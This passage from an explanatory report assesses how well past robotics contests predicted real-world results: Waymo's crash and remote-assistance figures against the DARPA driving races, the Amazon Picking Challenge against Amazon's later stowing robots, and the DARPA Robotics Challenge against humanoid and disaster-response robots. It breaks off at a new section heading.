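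Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where IIHS notes that the sample was relatively small. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers, so the higher rate was probably due to chance or an early problem. However, the two studies cover different crashes, and Waymo's figure does not rule out a high rate of minor ones.

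*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports the latest figures for California, covering July to September 2026. Waymo gave 4.08 million rides, 3% fewer than in the previous quarter, although September was a record month with 1.53 million. The company had stopped using freeways for more than two months and resumed at the end of July. Collisions fell from 291 to 201, or 6.0 per million miles, with the California Public Utilities Commission counting any contact, however slight. Cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times, or about four times per 100 rides and once every 200 miles.

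### Objections to the comparison

The average human driver may be the wrong standard. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls that standard better than nothing but still unlivable. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that the comparison is meant to show the effect on current roads, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers without knowing how many miles they drive. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than a better group, human drivers of recent models. That comparison accounts for the age of the cars but doesn't exclude drunk drivers.

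Critics also want more independent evaluation, and point out that the cars drive only on mapped urban roads and that severe crashes are rare, Quartz reported. The IIHS study is partly independent, since its researchers judged each crash themselves. But they had to use Waymo's mileage, and could not calculate rates for the other companies, which do not publish theirs. Waymo's percentages imply about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. That difference is far too large to be luck, but Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough to draw a conclusion about deaths alone. The restriction to mapped roads does not make the comparison unfair, because the human figures come from the same areas, but it does limit where the result applies. Those cities have little snow, for example, and the published comparison leaves out freeways.

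Empty cars could also make Waymo's service look safer than it is, because they have nobody inside to injure. In California last quarter, 47.9% of Waymo's miles had no rider aboard. Waymo answers persuasively that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not the seats are occupied. Crashes that deployed an airbag fell by as much as injury crashes did.

A stronger complaint is that crash rates miss other kinds of harm. They do not count a stalled car that delays a fire engine, or a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting a child. The record supports the claim that Waymo's cars crash much less than people do on the streets where they operate, but it does not show that they are better drivers in every respect.

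### The military goal

Congress had wanted driverless vehicles for the Army. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2001, passed before any of the races, it set a goal of making a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. Future Combat Systems, the Army's most ambitious attempt to modernise its vehicles, included several unmanned ones, but the Pentagon cancelled it in 2009.

The military missed the target almost completely. In 2015 the Army's tanks and infantry fighting vehicles still had crews. Soldiers had used thousands of ground robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, but these were mostly small, remote-controlled machines for inspecting and disposing of bombs. Ten years after the deadline, the Army was still experimenting with prototypes of larger robotic combat vehicles.

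A likely reason is that what worked for taxis does not transfer well to military use. Waymo can spend months mapping a city and send someone to close a car door. An army in enemy territory often has no recent map or reliable radio link, and an opponent will try to confuse the machine. The desert races included rough ground, but nobody was trying to confuse the vehicles.

### Ranking, level, timing and obstacle

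The 2007 race results were a poor predictor of which company would lead. Google had not entered, although several people from the top teams later worked on its driverless car project. GM had sponsored the winning car, but its own robotaxi business later closed.

The race showed fairly well how driverless cars performed in 2007, but it was a poor guide to their later performance. The racing cars were far worse than people at avoiding accidents, whereas Waymo's cars now crash less often than people do. Yet Waymo's cars stop for remote assistance about once every 200 miles, surprisingly close to the one failure per 100 miles that McBride and colleagues estimated for the racing cars. The two figures measure different things, since a remote worker may answer a question in seconds and public streets are much harder than the race course. Waymo has also cautioned regulators that a car that received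 help while stopped did not necessarily need it to continue. Still, the comparison suggests that engineers reduced crashes far more than they reduced the need for human help. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether the business makes money.

The race result didn't show when driverless cars would reach public roads, and people who had seen it gave estimates ranging from ten years to much longer. The best forecasts in 2007 and 2008 were cautious. The consensus was that driverless consumer cars were at least a decade away, and Thrun had doubts about them reaching showrooms.

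Thrun's reason for doubt was regulation, and GM also thought the largest obstacles might be human rather than technical. Regulation did cause delays. Waymo applied in January 2026 for approval to expand across California, and CPUC (2026) granted it on 14 August. But California had allowed testing since 2012, and Waymo needed eight more years before it could offer the public driverless rides, in a different state. The engineers who built Boss came closer to predicting the difficulty when they worried about proving that a car was safe. The race could not have revealed the trouble that Waymo had in the San Francisco power cut. The eleven finalists in the race each ran different software, so no single flaw could stop them all at once, and none had to share a remote helper with a thousand other cars.

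## Did the Amazon picking contests foresee what warehouse robots can do?

In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva Systems, whose robots carried shelves to warehouse workers. People still had to put products on the shelves ("stowing") and take them off ("picking"). From 2015 to 2017 Amazon held a yearly contest for robots that could do this work. These contests allow a closer comparison with real-world work than the driving races do, because Amazon also ran the warehouses, and in 2025 its engineers published detailed results from robots that stow goods in one of them.

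### The rules

At the 2015 contest in Seattle, each robot had 20 minutes to move 12 products from a shelf to a plastic container without human help. Teams knew all 25 possible products in advance (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016, *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge*). These included a box of crackers, a rubber duck and a wire-mesh pencil cup. The robot received a list of the products in each of the shelf's 12 compartments but had to work out how they were lying.

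A robot earned 10 points for delivering a product that had been alone in its bin, 15 if the product had one neighbour and 20 if it had more, plus up to 3 points if it was hard to pick. The robot lost 3 points for dropping the product, 5 for damaging one and 12 for removing the wrong one. The maximum score was 190. The penalty for damage was so small that a robot that damaged a product while delivering it still gained at least 5 points.

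Sixteen teams competed at RoboCup in 2016. Amazon filled the bins more densely and added a stowing task, in which the robot moved 12 products from a tote to a partly filled shelf. Each task had a 15-minute limit, and the teams knew all 39 possible products beforehand.

Amazon changed the rules again for 2017, when the contest moved to Nagoya, Japan. In each run, half of the products came from a set of 40 that teams had already seen, and the other half were new to them. Teams received the products 45 minutes before the run. They had 15 minutes to stow 20 items and another 15 to pick 10 of 32 items and put them in cardboard boxes. The top eight teams went on to a final that combined the two tasks. Each robot had to stow 16 products alongside 16 already in place, which the judges had vigorously rearranged, and then pick an order of 10.

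The new products were much harder to recognize, but they were easier to reach because teams could now build their own storage instead of using Amazon's deep, narrow shelf. The winners chose two open-topped boxes that their robot could reach into from above. Scores from different years are therefore not comparable.

### Learning a product in 45 minutes

The 2017 winner was Cartman, built by a team from the Australian Centre for Robotic Vision. Morrison, Tow and colleagues (2017) explain in *Cartman* how the robot handled the new products. The team had already trained an image-recognition network on about 200 labelled pictures of the 40 known products. When the new products arrived, team members photographed each one in seven positions under the robot's camera. Software cut each product out of its background, and a person corrected the mistakes. This took about seven minutes. The network then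 trained on the enlarged set of pictures until shortly before the run.

More pictures would have made the network slightly more accurate, but would have left less time for training. Clutter was a bigger problem. The network performed much worse with many products in view, so Cartman took the topmost ones first when it could and sometimes moved unwanted ones to get a clearer view.

### The results, and how fast the robots really were

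The Technical University of Berlin won in 2015 with 148 points. Its robot picked ten correct products and one wrong one. MIT came second with seven products and 88 points, and the third team picked three products and scored 35 points. The 26 teams picked 36 correct products between them, and about half scored nothing.

Eppner, Höfer and colleagues report in *Lessons from the Amazon Picking Challenge* that the Berlin team later ran the same robot ten more times on the contest's shelf arrangements. It averaged 117.6 points, and only one run, with 72 points, would have lost to MIT. The ranking was therefore fairly secure, but the robot scored higher in the contest than it usually did.

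Team Delft, from the Netherlands, won both tasks in 2016. News reports credited its robot with 100 picks an hour, over three times the speed of the 2015 winner, and Engadget (2016) gave its failure rate as 16.7%. The team's own account, Hernandez, Bharatheesha and colleagues (2016), in *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016*, also mentions roughly 100 items an hour, but the times it gives for the two runs show that this was the robot's stowing speed:

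| Robot | Task | Products handled correctly | Time | Products per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TU Berlin, 2015 | picking | 10 of 12 | 20 min (the limit) | 30 |
| Team Delft, 2016 | picking | 9 of 12 | 14 min 45 s | 37 |
| Team Delft, 2016 | stowing | 11 of 12 | 7 min 10 s | 92 |
| Cartman, 2017 final | stowing, then picking | 14 of 16, then all 9 available | 27 min | 51 |

The winning picking speed rose by only about a fifth between 2015 and 2016, although the bins were more crowded in 2016. The threefold improvement reported in the news came from comparing a picking run with a stowing run.

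The 16.7% failure rate is correct if it covers both tasks, since Team Delft's robot failed on four of 24 products. Its failure rate was 25% in picking and 8% in stowing. The figure might instead come from the year before, when the Berlin robot missed two of 12 products, which is also 16.7%.

Cartman won the 2017 final with 272 points. Morrison and colleagues write that it could perform about 120 picks an hour, but this includes failed attempts, since an attempt took 30 seconds on average. Only 63% of attempts in the final lifted a product. In a 7.2-hour test, Cartman made 622 successful grasps, or about 86 an hour. In the trade press, *Amazon Picking Challenge winners half ready for deployment* (Tobe, 2017) gives picking speeds of up to 272, which is Cartman's score in points.

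### Where the human figure of 400 comes from

Almost every account of the contests compares the robots with a person who picks 400 items an hour. The papers on the 2016 and 2017 winners both take this figure from Correll and colleagues, who cite no source for it and don't describe how it was measured. They also write that Amazon's workers need 5 to 10 seconds per item, which would be 360 to 720 an hour. Two of the paper's co-authors, Joseph Romano and Peter Wurman, had worked at Kiva and helped to organise the contest, so the figure may well reflect inside knowledge and is best treated as an informed estimate.

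The estimate of human speed is also for picking rather than stowing. Amazon later measured its staff at stowing, and they averaged 243 items an hour on one warehouse floor in March 2025. If people stowed at about that rate in 2016, Team Delft's robot worked at more than a third of human speed in its stowing run, rather than the quarter that news reports suggested. In picking, it worked at less than a tenth of human speed.

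### One pick, step by step

Team Delft used an industrial arm on a rail, with a camera and a long, thin gripper that could suck or pinch. *Integrating Different Levels of Automation*, a longer paper by the team (Hernández, Bharatheesha and colleagues, 2018), describes the sequence. The arm first held the camera in front of the right bin. A neural network found the product in the picture in about 0.15 seconds. Another program then compared the camera's depth measurements with a stored 3D model of the product to work out which way it was lying. The result had to be accurate to within 5 millimetres.

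Next, the software chose whether to pinch the product or apply suction from the front, the side or above. It ranked the possible contact points and took the first one where the gripper could reach in and pull the product out without hitting anything. The team had computed all movements outside the shelf in advance, so the software only had to plan the short movements in and out of the bin.

After pulling the product out, the robot checked the air pressure in the suction cup. If the seal had held, the arm dropped the product into the tote. If not, the software treated the product as having fallen back into the bin and put it at the end of the queue for another try. When the robot could not find a product, it looked again from other angles before moving on to the next one. A successful operation took 34 seconds on average, 22 of them spent moving.

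The robot attempted 44 operations in its two winning runs, including six to move an obstructing product aside. Of the 44, 25 succeeded and 19 failed. (The paper's conclusion gives 43 correct out of 44, which contradicts its own table.) Three failed because the robot could not locate the product properly, six because it lost its grip, and ten because the software found no path that avoided touching something else. In a crowded bin there may be no such path, though a person would push the neighbouring products aside. The team concluded that manipulation requires contact with the surroundings, and that a reliable robot would need to sense force.

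The Berlin robot of 2015 had worked more like that. It deliberately pushed its suction cup into the product and against the walls of the bin, using the resulting forces to guide itself. It had different weaknesses, and failed in 35 of 120 attempts during the repeat runs. Thirteen of those failures came from poor object recognition, nine from bulky products that got stuck on the way out, and nine from products too small for the arm's precision.

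Cartman had a better way of checking its work. Scales under the containers weighed whatever it lifted, and if the weight didn't match the expected product, the robot looked at the item again with a second camera. It recovered by itself from all but ten of the 241 failed attempts in its long test. As with Boss in the 2007 driving race, recovering from errors mattered more than avoiding them. The fourth-placed team in the 2017 final had a higher grasp success rate (79%) than Cartman, but Cartman was the only robot to finish its order.

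Some robots failed for reasons that had little to do with picking. In 2015 one promising entry wound its vacuum hose around its arm because its planning software did not account for the hose. Other teams made last-minute software changes that went wrong. The lighting in the hall interfered with several robots, so the team from Duke University taped an umbrella to the top of theirs.

### Why suction beat fingers

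In Correll and colleagues' survey of the 2015 teams, nine teams reported using suction, and eight of them scored points. More teams relied on fingers alone, but only five of those scored. Half of the teams without suction said afterwards that they would add it.

Suction let the teams avoid much of the difficulty of planning a grasp. Fingers have to press on an object from opposite sides with their forces lined up, or the object twists away, so the robot needs to know the object's shape and position accurately and needs free space on both sides. A suction cup needs only one patch of surface. The Berlin team fitted its cup to a narrow vacuum cleaner nozzle, which slid easily between products and could lift 1.5 kilograms. An ordinary vacuum cleaner also keeps pulling air when the seal is imperfect, so the cup didn't have to land in exactly the right place.

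The choice of products also helped the robots. Only two of the 25 products in 2015, a mesh pencil cup and a set of foam balls, were hard to hold by suction. The bins were also much emptier than real ones, so a robot could usually pull a product straight out. When robots lifted soft-cover books by the front cover, the pages hung loose. Correll and colleagues warned that this could damage the books, but the contest's scoring made the risk acceptable.

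### From packages to loose products

Amazon's first large success was with sealed packages. Its Robin robots, which it began to introduce in 2020, lift them out of a pile one at a time so that other machines can sort them. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that the robots handled up to 6 million packages a day and had handled over 2 billion in total. The software ranks possible picks by their chance of success, which it has learned to estimate from earlier picks (*Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*, 2023).

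Robin's job resembles the easier half of the 2016 contest. Robin has to move every package in the pile, so it can start with whichever is easiest to lift, whereas a picking robot has to retrieve one particular product, which may be behind others.

Amazon introduced Sparrow in 2022 and calls it the first robot in its warehouses that can detect, select and handle individual items from its stock. *Amazon's new robot is capable of handling millions of different products* (Day, 2022) described it as a milestone in the company's efforts to rely less on human pickers. Sparrow moves items from one container to another, so it doesn't have to reach into a shelf. Its launch showed that Amazon considered the technology useful, but not how fast or reliably the robot works.

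Robots took longer to cope with the shelves. Amazon stores most of its small goods in fabric pods, tall four-sided bookcases with elastic bands across each bin to hold the contents in. Fortune (2025) reports that earlier robots could not feel the soft fabric, so they either made an emergency stop when they met it or smashed through it. In May 2025 Amazon presented Vulcan, a robot with touch sensors. The company estimated that Vulcan could pick and stow 75% of the items in a typical warehouse at about the speed of its staff, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Unveils Robot That Can Pick and Stow Items By Touch*.

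### The stowing results

The best evidence about such a robot comes from *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Amazon's engineers. The paper does not use the name Vulcan, but the robot it describes has the same built-in conveyor belts and does the same job. The engineers wanted a robot that could stow 80% of the items in a warehouse, at 300 an hour, for more than 20 hours a day.

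The robot chooses from up to 32 waiting products, looking for the combination of product and bin most likely to work quickly. One mechanism pulls the elastic bands aside. The main arm then holds the product between two paddles, pushes the contents of the bin over with a thin metal plank if necessary, and runs the conveyor belts on the paddles to slide the product in. The robot uses force sensors to check whether it has made enough room. If it hasn't, it returns the product to the waiting stock.

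By the time of the paper, the robots had stowed over 500,000 items in a working warehouse. People reviewed the latest 100,000 attempts and found these outcomes:

| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Stowed correctly | 85.9% |
| Not stowed, but the robot kept hold of the product | 9.3% |
| A product fell to the floor | 3.8% |
| A product suffered damage | 0.2% |
| Other faults, such as a product sticking out of the bin | 0.8% |

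The robot succeeded in 91% of attempts when there was already enough space, but in only 67% when it had to push other products aside first.

In March 2025 the robots averaged 224 items an hour, 8% fewer than people on the same floor, who averaged 243. In a separate test at a single station, the robot reached 308 an hour, and 326 with software trained to predict which attempts would fail. It is unclear whether the robots can keep up that pace for months.

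For a business, the faults matter more than the speed. If an attempt fails but the robot keeps hold of the product, it loses only time, a little under 20 seconds on average. But a person has to deal with each product that falls or breaks. At the published rates and 224 stows an hour, that would be about ten products an hour at every station. Hudson and colleagues acknowledge that expanding the system will require a disproportionate effort to reduce these faults, and that damage must be very rare for such a robot to be commercially viable.

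The volume was still tiny compared with the more than 14 billion items Amazon's workers stow by hand each year. At that rate, they stow 500,000 in about 19 minutes. At the time of writing, the engineers were beginning to deploy the system more widely.

### The latest figures, and what people still do

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, a survey from November 2026, collects companies' own reports. Amazon now operates more than a million robots, but that total includes the machines that carry shelves, so it doesn't measure how much picking the robots do. Agility Robotics reports that its humanoid robots have moved more than 100,000 totes for the logistics company GXO, but moving a container is much easier than finding one product inside it. Skild AI, which sells software for controlling robots, reports that it has more than 60 paying customers and that about 90% of its revenue comes from handling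 objects. The figures from Agility and Skild don't include how often their robots fail or people step in, so they are weaker evidence than Amazon's stowing paper.

People still do a large part of the work around these robots. At the stowing stations, one worker supplies three robots, taking each product out of its tote, checking it for damage or an expired date, holding back anything unsuitable, such as liquids, and placing the rest on a conveyor. If each robot stows 224 items an hour, the three together stow about 670 for each hour of this worker's time, compared with 243 for a person stowing by hand. The real labor saving must be smaller, because other people pick up fallen products, clear jams and maintain the machines.

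Workers also stow the products that robots can't handle, and they take over from Amazon's picking robot when an item is too difficult for it. Amazon uses Vulcan mainly for the top and bottom rows of the pods, where people would need a ladder or have to crouch, and leaves the middle rows to its staff. Hudson and colleagues estimate that giving only the top rows to robots would make the human stowers 4.5% faster.

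### How well the contests predicted this

The rankings were a poor guide to who would lead the industry. Amazon, the organiser, developed its own robots. Kostas Bekris, a co-author of the papers on Robin, came from Rutgers University, whose team had finished seventh in 2015. No purely commercial team entered that year, and Correll and colleagues suspect that companies stayed away because entrants had to publish their software and designs. The rankings also did not predict the next contest very well. The Australian team that won in 2017 had placed sixth in picking and fourteenth in stowing the year before, though the German team NimbRo came second in both years.

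The contests were a mixed guide to methods. Most of the 2015 teams agreed that robots would not need human-like hands for wide deployment, and the stowing robot supports that view, since it uses paddles, a plank and a separate hook for the elastic bands. But robots that used suction had won the contests, and the stowing robot does not hold products with suction. Hudson and colleagues point out that suction can pull boxes apart and crease books, and the contest's scoring had penalized such damage only lightly.

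The contest scores can't be compared directly with later warehouse performance. Team Delft's robot stowed 11 of 12 products, or 92%, and Amazon's robot scored 86% nine years later, but the contest counted every product stowed by the end, including after retries, whereas Amazon counted single attempts. Team Delft's robot succeeded on 57% of its attempts over its two runs. Amazon's robot was also more than twice as fast and faced a far harder task, with over a million different products, tightly packed bins and elastic bands. The contests did correctly show which task was easier. Hernandez and colleagues concluded in 2016 that existing technology could handle picking from a pile of varied products, but that retrieving items from cluttered spaces remained an open problem. Robin was handling piles of packages four years later, while robots weren't working with the fabric pods until about 2025.

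Nobody predicted a firm date from the results. Correll and colleagues thought that robots could automate this kind of work with "existing or near-future technologies", and sooner than many other jobs, but that doing so would probably take substantial scientific progress. Both statements were reasonable but too vague to help a warehouse manager decide when to buy. Robin came five years after the first contest and Sparrow seven years after it. Amazon reported robots that stowed at nearly human speed ten years after it.

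The contests were most useful for identifying the problems robots would face in real warehouses. After the first contest, Correll and colleagues named tightly packed bins, speed and reliability as the main differences between the contest and warehouse work, and predicted that robots would have to push products aside and sense contact. Team Delft reached the same conclusion after its software rejected many grasps in the 2016 contest. Amazon's stowing robot now does both, but it still performs worst when it has to make room for an item.

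Because of minor supply problems in 2015, some of the rubber ducks came in plastic bags and some did not, and the crayon boxes came in two designs. The organisers let each team choose the version it preferred, but warehouse robots have to handle whatever arrives. The contests also could not reveal problems with the elastic bands on Amazon's warehouse shelves, because the contest shelves had none. Amazon's robot failed to clear the bands completely in 4.8% of its stows, and this was the leading cause of products falling to the floor.

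## What did the DARPA Robotics Challenge show about humanoid robots?

The DARPA Robotics Challenge, which ran from 2012 to 2015, was a contest for robots that could help after a disaster. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. According to *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, edited by Spenko, Buerger and Iagnemma (2018), radiation kept people away from much of the damage, and robots achieved little in their place. Robohub reported that thick shielding and power cuts also interrupted the robots' communications.

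Power plants have doors, stairs and valves built for people, so DARPA wanted robots that could handle these and use human tools and vehicles. The robots did not have to be humanoid, but most were. DARPA gave several teams an Atlas, a two-legged humanoid that Boston Dynamics had built.

### The trials and the finals

Sixteen teams took part in the trials in Florida in December 2013. Their robots attempted eight separate tasks, such as climbing a ladder and attaching a hose, with up to 30 minutes for each. The robots had power cords, and safety lines to catch them if they fell. According to DARPA (2013), the Japanese start-up SCHAFT won with 27 of 32 points, seven more than the runner-up, the Florida research institute IHMC. Google had just bought SCHAFT, which withdrew the next year to work on a commercial product.

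The finals took place in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015. Each robot worked without cords or safety lines and had an hour to drive a small vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in plasterboard, do a surprise task, get past rubble and climb four stairs. Each task was worth one point, and time broke ties. Teams had one run a day, and only the better run counted.

DARPA (2014) had announced that nobody would be allowed to help a robot that fell or got stuck. By the finals it had relaxed this rule. A team could ask for a reset and put its robot back on its feet, but it lost at least ten minutes by doing so.

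### How people controlled the robots

The operators worked in a garage on the other side of the fairground and could not see the course. Their robots could balance, walk and reach by themselves, but people made most of the decisions. To turn the valve, for example, an operator typically guided the robot towards it and marked it in a camera image. Software then worked out the valve's exact position and size, and the robot reached for it while the operator watched for mistakes.

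DARPA deliberately limited communication with the robots. During the valve, wall, surprise and rubble tasks, robots could send pictures and 3D scans only in one-second bursts, with gaps of up to 30 seconds. The gaps shrank during the run and ended after about 45 minutes. A slow link of 9,600 bits per second stayed open throughout. At 300 million bits per second, each burst could carry as much data as the slow link could in almost nine hours. Robots often stood motionless for minutes while they waited for a better connection, according to The New York Times' *Korean Robot Makers Walk Off With $2 Million Prize* (2015).

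DARPA meant the interruptions in communications to reward autonomy, but most teams relied heavily on their operators. Spenko and colleagues point out that the interruptions were predictable, and that teams could use any number of operators and knew most of the tasks well enough to practise them.

### The results

KAIST, a South Korean university, won the $2 million first prize. These were the top seven teams:

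| Team | How the robot moved | Trials, 2013 (of 32) | Finals, 2015 (of 8) | Time in finals (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST | two legs, or wheels when kneeling | 8 | 8 | 44:28 |
| IHMC | two legs (Atlas) | 20 | 8 | 50:26 |
| Tartan Rescue (Carnegie Mellon) | four limbs with tracks | 18 | 8 | 55:15 |
| NimbRo Rescue (Bonn) | four legs with wheels | did not compete | 7 | 34:00 |
| RoboSimian (NASA) | four limbs, with wheels | 14 | 7 | 47:59 |
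| MIT | two legs (Atlas) | 16 | 7 | 50:25 |
| WPI-CMU | two legs (Atlas) | 11 | 7 | 56:06 |

The official results list 23 teams, though some accounts, including Scientific American's *Korean Robot Takes Home $2M Prize in DARPA Challenge*, mention 25. Counting each team's better run, the teams together scored 93 of a possible 184 points, and four teams scored nothing. A person with no athletic training had completed the course in about two minutes, roughly 20 times faster than the winner.

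The seven teams that used Atlas scored 8, 7, 7, 5, 3, 2 and 0 points. Their robots differed in details such as the hands, but the spread suggests that software and operators mattered at least as much as the machine.

Robots fell 26 times in the official runs. DARPA's organisers describe this as just over half of all runs, but the share of runs with a fall was lower because IHMC's robot fell twice on the first day. People had to help the robot up after all but one of the falls.

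### Why a robot with wheels won

KAIST had tied with two other teams for ninth place at the trials, according to Vision Systems Design's *Google’s Schaft humanoid robot wins DARPA Robotics Challenge*. Its engineers concluded that wheels were an advantage on flat ground and fitted them to the knees of their next robot, DRC-HUBO+. It could kneel and roll between tasks, which was faster than walking and gave it a lower, wider base. It stood up to climb the stairs.

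KAIST won because its robot could roll over the easy ground on wheels and still climb the stairs at the end. NimbRo's robot, which also had wheels, scored seven points in only 34 minutes but did not attempt the stairs, and neither did RoboSimian.

The course also favoured wheels more than DARPA had intended. Robots could either walk over tilted cinder blocks or clear a path through debris, and the debris was so light that heavy wheeled robots pushed through it. Robohub's *Don’t be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA’s Robotics Challenge* (2015) reported that KAIST's team complained this was too easy, because it had practised a harder version. DARPA's organisers acknowledged that heavier debris might have favoured the walking robots.

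Wheels and tracks did not prevent falls either. Tartan Rescue's tracked robot, CHIMP, fell on the first day. It had opened the door and left its arms stretched out in front, and it toppled over when it met a change in slope of two or three degrees. Gill Pratt, who ran the contest for DARPA, had cited CHIMP as a robot that essentially could not fall. CHIMP was the only robot that got up by itself, and it went on to finish all eight tasks.

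### Operator error

For *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues asked the teams what had gone wrong and reviewed videos of the runs. The researchers were members of the WPI-CMU team, and one of their aims was to settle an argument with Tartan Rescue, the other team with people from Carnegie Mellon. Tartan Rescue's robot, CHIMP, had fallen and performed very differently on the two days, whereas WPI-CMU's walking robot, which was supposedly less stable, had stayed upright on both. One explanation was that Tartan Rescue had been in more of a hurry.

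The paper reports no sign that any robot lost its balance by moving too fast, but hurrying did affect the operators. Operators on all of the top six teams made major errors that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. The paper attributes "a large fraction" of the errors across the teams to operators, but gives no percentage.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the reports were voluntary and teams judged their own mistakes. WPI-CMU came seventh, just outside the group that the paper singles out. Operator error was also only one of many causes of problems. IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU all missed software bugs despite extensive testing on copies of the course. KAIST had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with, and a Japanese team's robot fell after a 4-centimetre error in its estimate of the ground's height. The reports show that even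 the best teams made serious operator errors, but not that operators caused most of the falls.

### Handrails and getting up

No robot used the stair rail or steadied itself against a wall or door frame. Doing so would be mechanically easier than balancing unaided, for a robot as well as a person, but it is difficult to handle in software. Atlas's controllers worked out how to move the joints by repeatedly solving an optimisation problem that included the forces at each point of contact. When a hand touches a rail, the number of forces changes, and the solution can jump and jerk the robot. WPI-CMU dealt with such changes by phasing in contacts. IHMC avoided the rail because faulty wrist sensors and stiff joints made it hard to control how firmly Atlas's arms pushed.

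Getting out of the vehicle was the exception. KAIST, Tartan Rescue, RoboSimian and WPI-CMU all had their robots lean on the vehicle or hold it for support. This also had risks, and Tartan Rescue's robot, CHIMP, got caught on the car.

Atlas could not reliably get up after a fall because it was top-heavy and its arms were too weak. Teams also feared breaking their robots, so they practised with safety lines and had little experience of real falls. IHMC later reported that once its operators knew a fall would not end the run, they let the robot walk faster, and it fell less often.

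### Slow and steady

WPI-CMU decided to move slowly enough to avoid falls while still finishing within the hour. Its robot took one 40-centimetre step every four seconds. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, in *NO FALLS, NO RESETS*, describe how the software also watched for signs of a fall. In simplified form, it kept calculating a point on the ground

*p* = *c* + *v*√(*z*/*g*) + *Fz*/*mg*

where *c* is the point directly below the robot's centre of mass, *v* is the horizontal speed of that centre, *z* is its height, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *F* is any outside push and *m* is the robot's mass. Roughly speaking, the robot needs support at *p* if it is to come to rest without falling. When the robot was working with its hands and *p* came too close to the edge of the area covered by its feet, the software froze the robot so that an operator could step in.

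Suppose a 150-kilogram robot has its centre of mass 1 metre above the ground. It is drifting forward at 0.1 metres per second, and a 75-newton force is pushing it the same way. The drift puts *p* about 3 centimetres ahead of the centre of mass, and the push adds about 5 more, for a total of about 8. If the safe area ends 7 centimetres ahead of the centre of mass, the robot freezes.

On the second day, the robot's right forearm failed just as it started to cut the wall. The arm wedged the drill into the plasterboard and pushed the robot backwards. The software froze the robot in time, and the operators recovered it without a fall.

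WPI-CMU scored seven points on each day and failed only the wall task, once because of a program design error and once because of a problem with the robot's forearm. It was the only team that attempted every task on both days without a fall or a reset. But DARPA counted only the better run, so scoring seven points twice didn't improve the team's ranking. WPI-CMU was the slowest of the four teams with seven points, which put it seventh overall.

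Whether a robot needed people to help it may be a better guide to how it would do in an actual disaster than its team's rank. Atkeson and colleagues argue that a robot is useless in a nuclear accident if people have to go in and rescue it. Of the teams that attempted every task, they think only WPI-CMU and Tartan Rescue would have survived both days without being rescued. They also say that no robot in the contest, including their own, could have coped with the real Fukushima site.

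### Two verdicts in 2015

An IEEE Spectrum magazine video of falling robots drew 1.4 million views in a month. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* called the contest a failure by its own standards. The 2012 plan had included breaking through a concrete panel and climbing an industrial ladder, but in the finals robots had to cut plasterboard and climb four stairs instead. The article also objected that DARPA had dropped its requirement that fallen robots get up by themselves.

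Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, argued on Robohub that the falls gave the wrong impression. Eighteen months earlier, the robots had hung from safety lines and needed far more remote control. He thought people should look at the trend, and expected robots to become faster as they became more autonomous.

Templeton was right that the falls were a poor guide to how well robots would eventually balance. In November 2017 Boston Dynamics released a video of a newer Atlas doing a backflip. A video shows only a robot's best performance, but the backflip was far beyond anything robots did in the finals.

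Popular Science made the stronger argument about disaster response. Its article compared the finals to the 2004 desert race, which no car finished, and called for a tougher sequel. DARPA never held one for humanoids. In its next big contest for ground robots, the Subterranean Challenge, robots explored tunnels and caves, and the team that won in 2021 relied mainly on four-legged robots.

### What worked at real disasters

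The most useful robots at Fukushima have been small and specialised. In April 2011 remote-controlled PackBots, tracked machines that armies use for bomb disposal, measured radiation inside the reactor buildings. A Japanese tracked robot, Quince, joined them in June but got stranded that October when its communication cable failed.

The hardest job has been examining the melted fuel inside the reactors' containment vessels. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had to insert its robots through pipes roughly 10 to 14 centimetres wide. A snake-like robot got stuck in reactor 1 in April 2015, two months before the finals. In February 2017 radiation damaged the camera of a robot in reactor 2 after about two hours. That July a small swimming robot photographed what was probably melted fuel in reactor 3. In November 2024 TEPCO used a long telescopic device to recover its first sample, which weighed less than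 a gram.

DARPA had assumed that robots would work in places built for people. The reactor buildings fit that assumption, but a human-sized robot could not have entered the containment vessels.

Rescuers elsewhere have also used robots with simpler shapes than humanoids. In 2017 they sent a snake-like robot from Carnegie Mellon into a building that collapsed in the Mexico City earthquake. Paris firefighters used a tracked robot to spray water inside Notre-Dame in 2019. In 2023 New York's fire department sent Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, into a collapsed car park. These robots mostly inspected the sites or sprayed water, and did not drive vehicles or use power tools. There is little sign of humanoids doing such work.

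### What became of the robots and companies

SCHAFT, the winner of the trials, never brought a robot to market, and Google's parent company closed it in 2018. Rainbow, the KAIST spin-off that built the winning robot in 2015, went public in 2021, and Samsung moved to become its largest shareholder at the end of 2024. Until then, though, Rainbow had mainly sold robot arms. Boston Dynamics found customers for Spot before it did for Atlas, and replaced the hydraulic Atlas with an electric model in 2024.

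Some participants later built humanoids for factories, where such robots have done a little paid work since 2024. Jerry Pratt, who led IHMC's team, became chief technology officer of the humanoid company Figure. Engineers who worked on NASA's Valkyrie, which scored no points at the trials, founded Apptronik, a competitor of Figure.

### What the scores predicted
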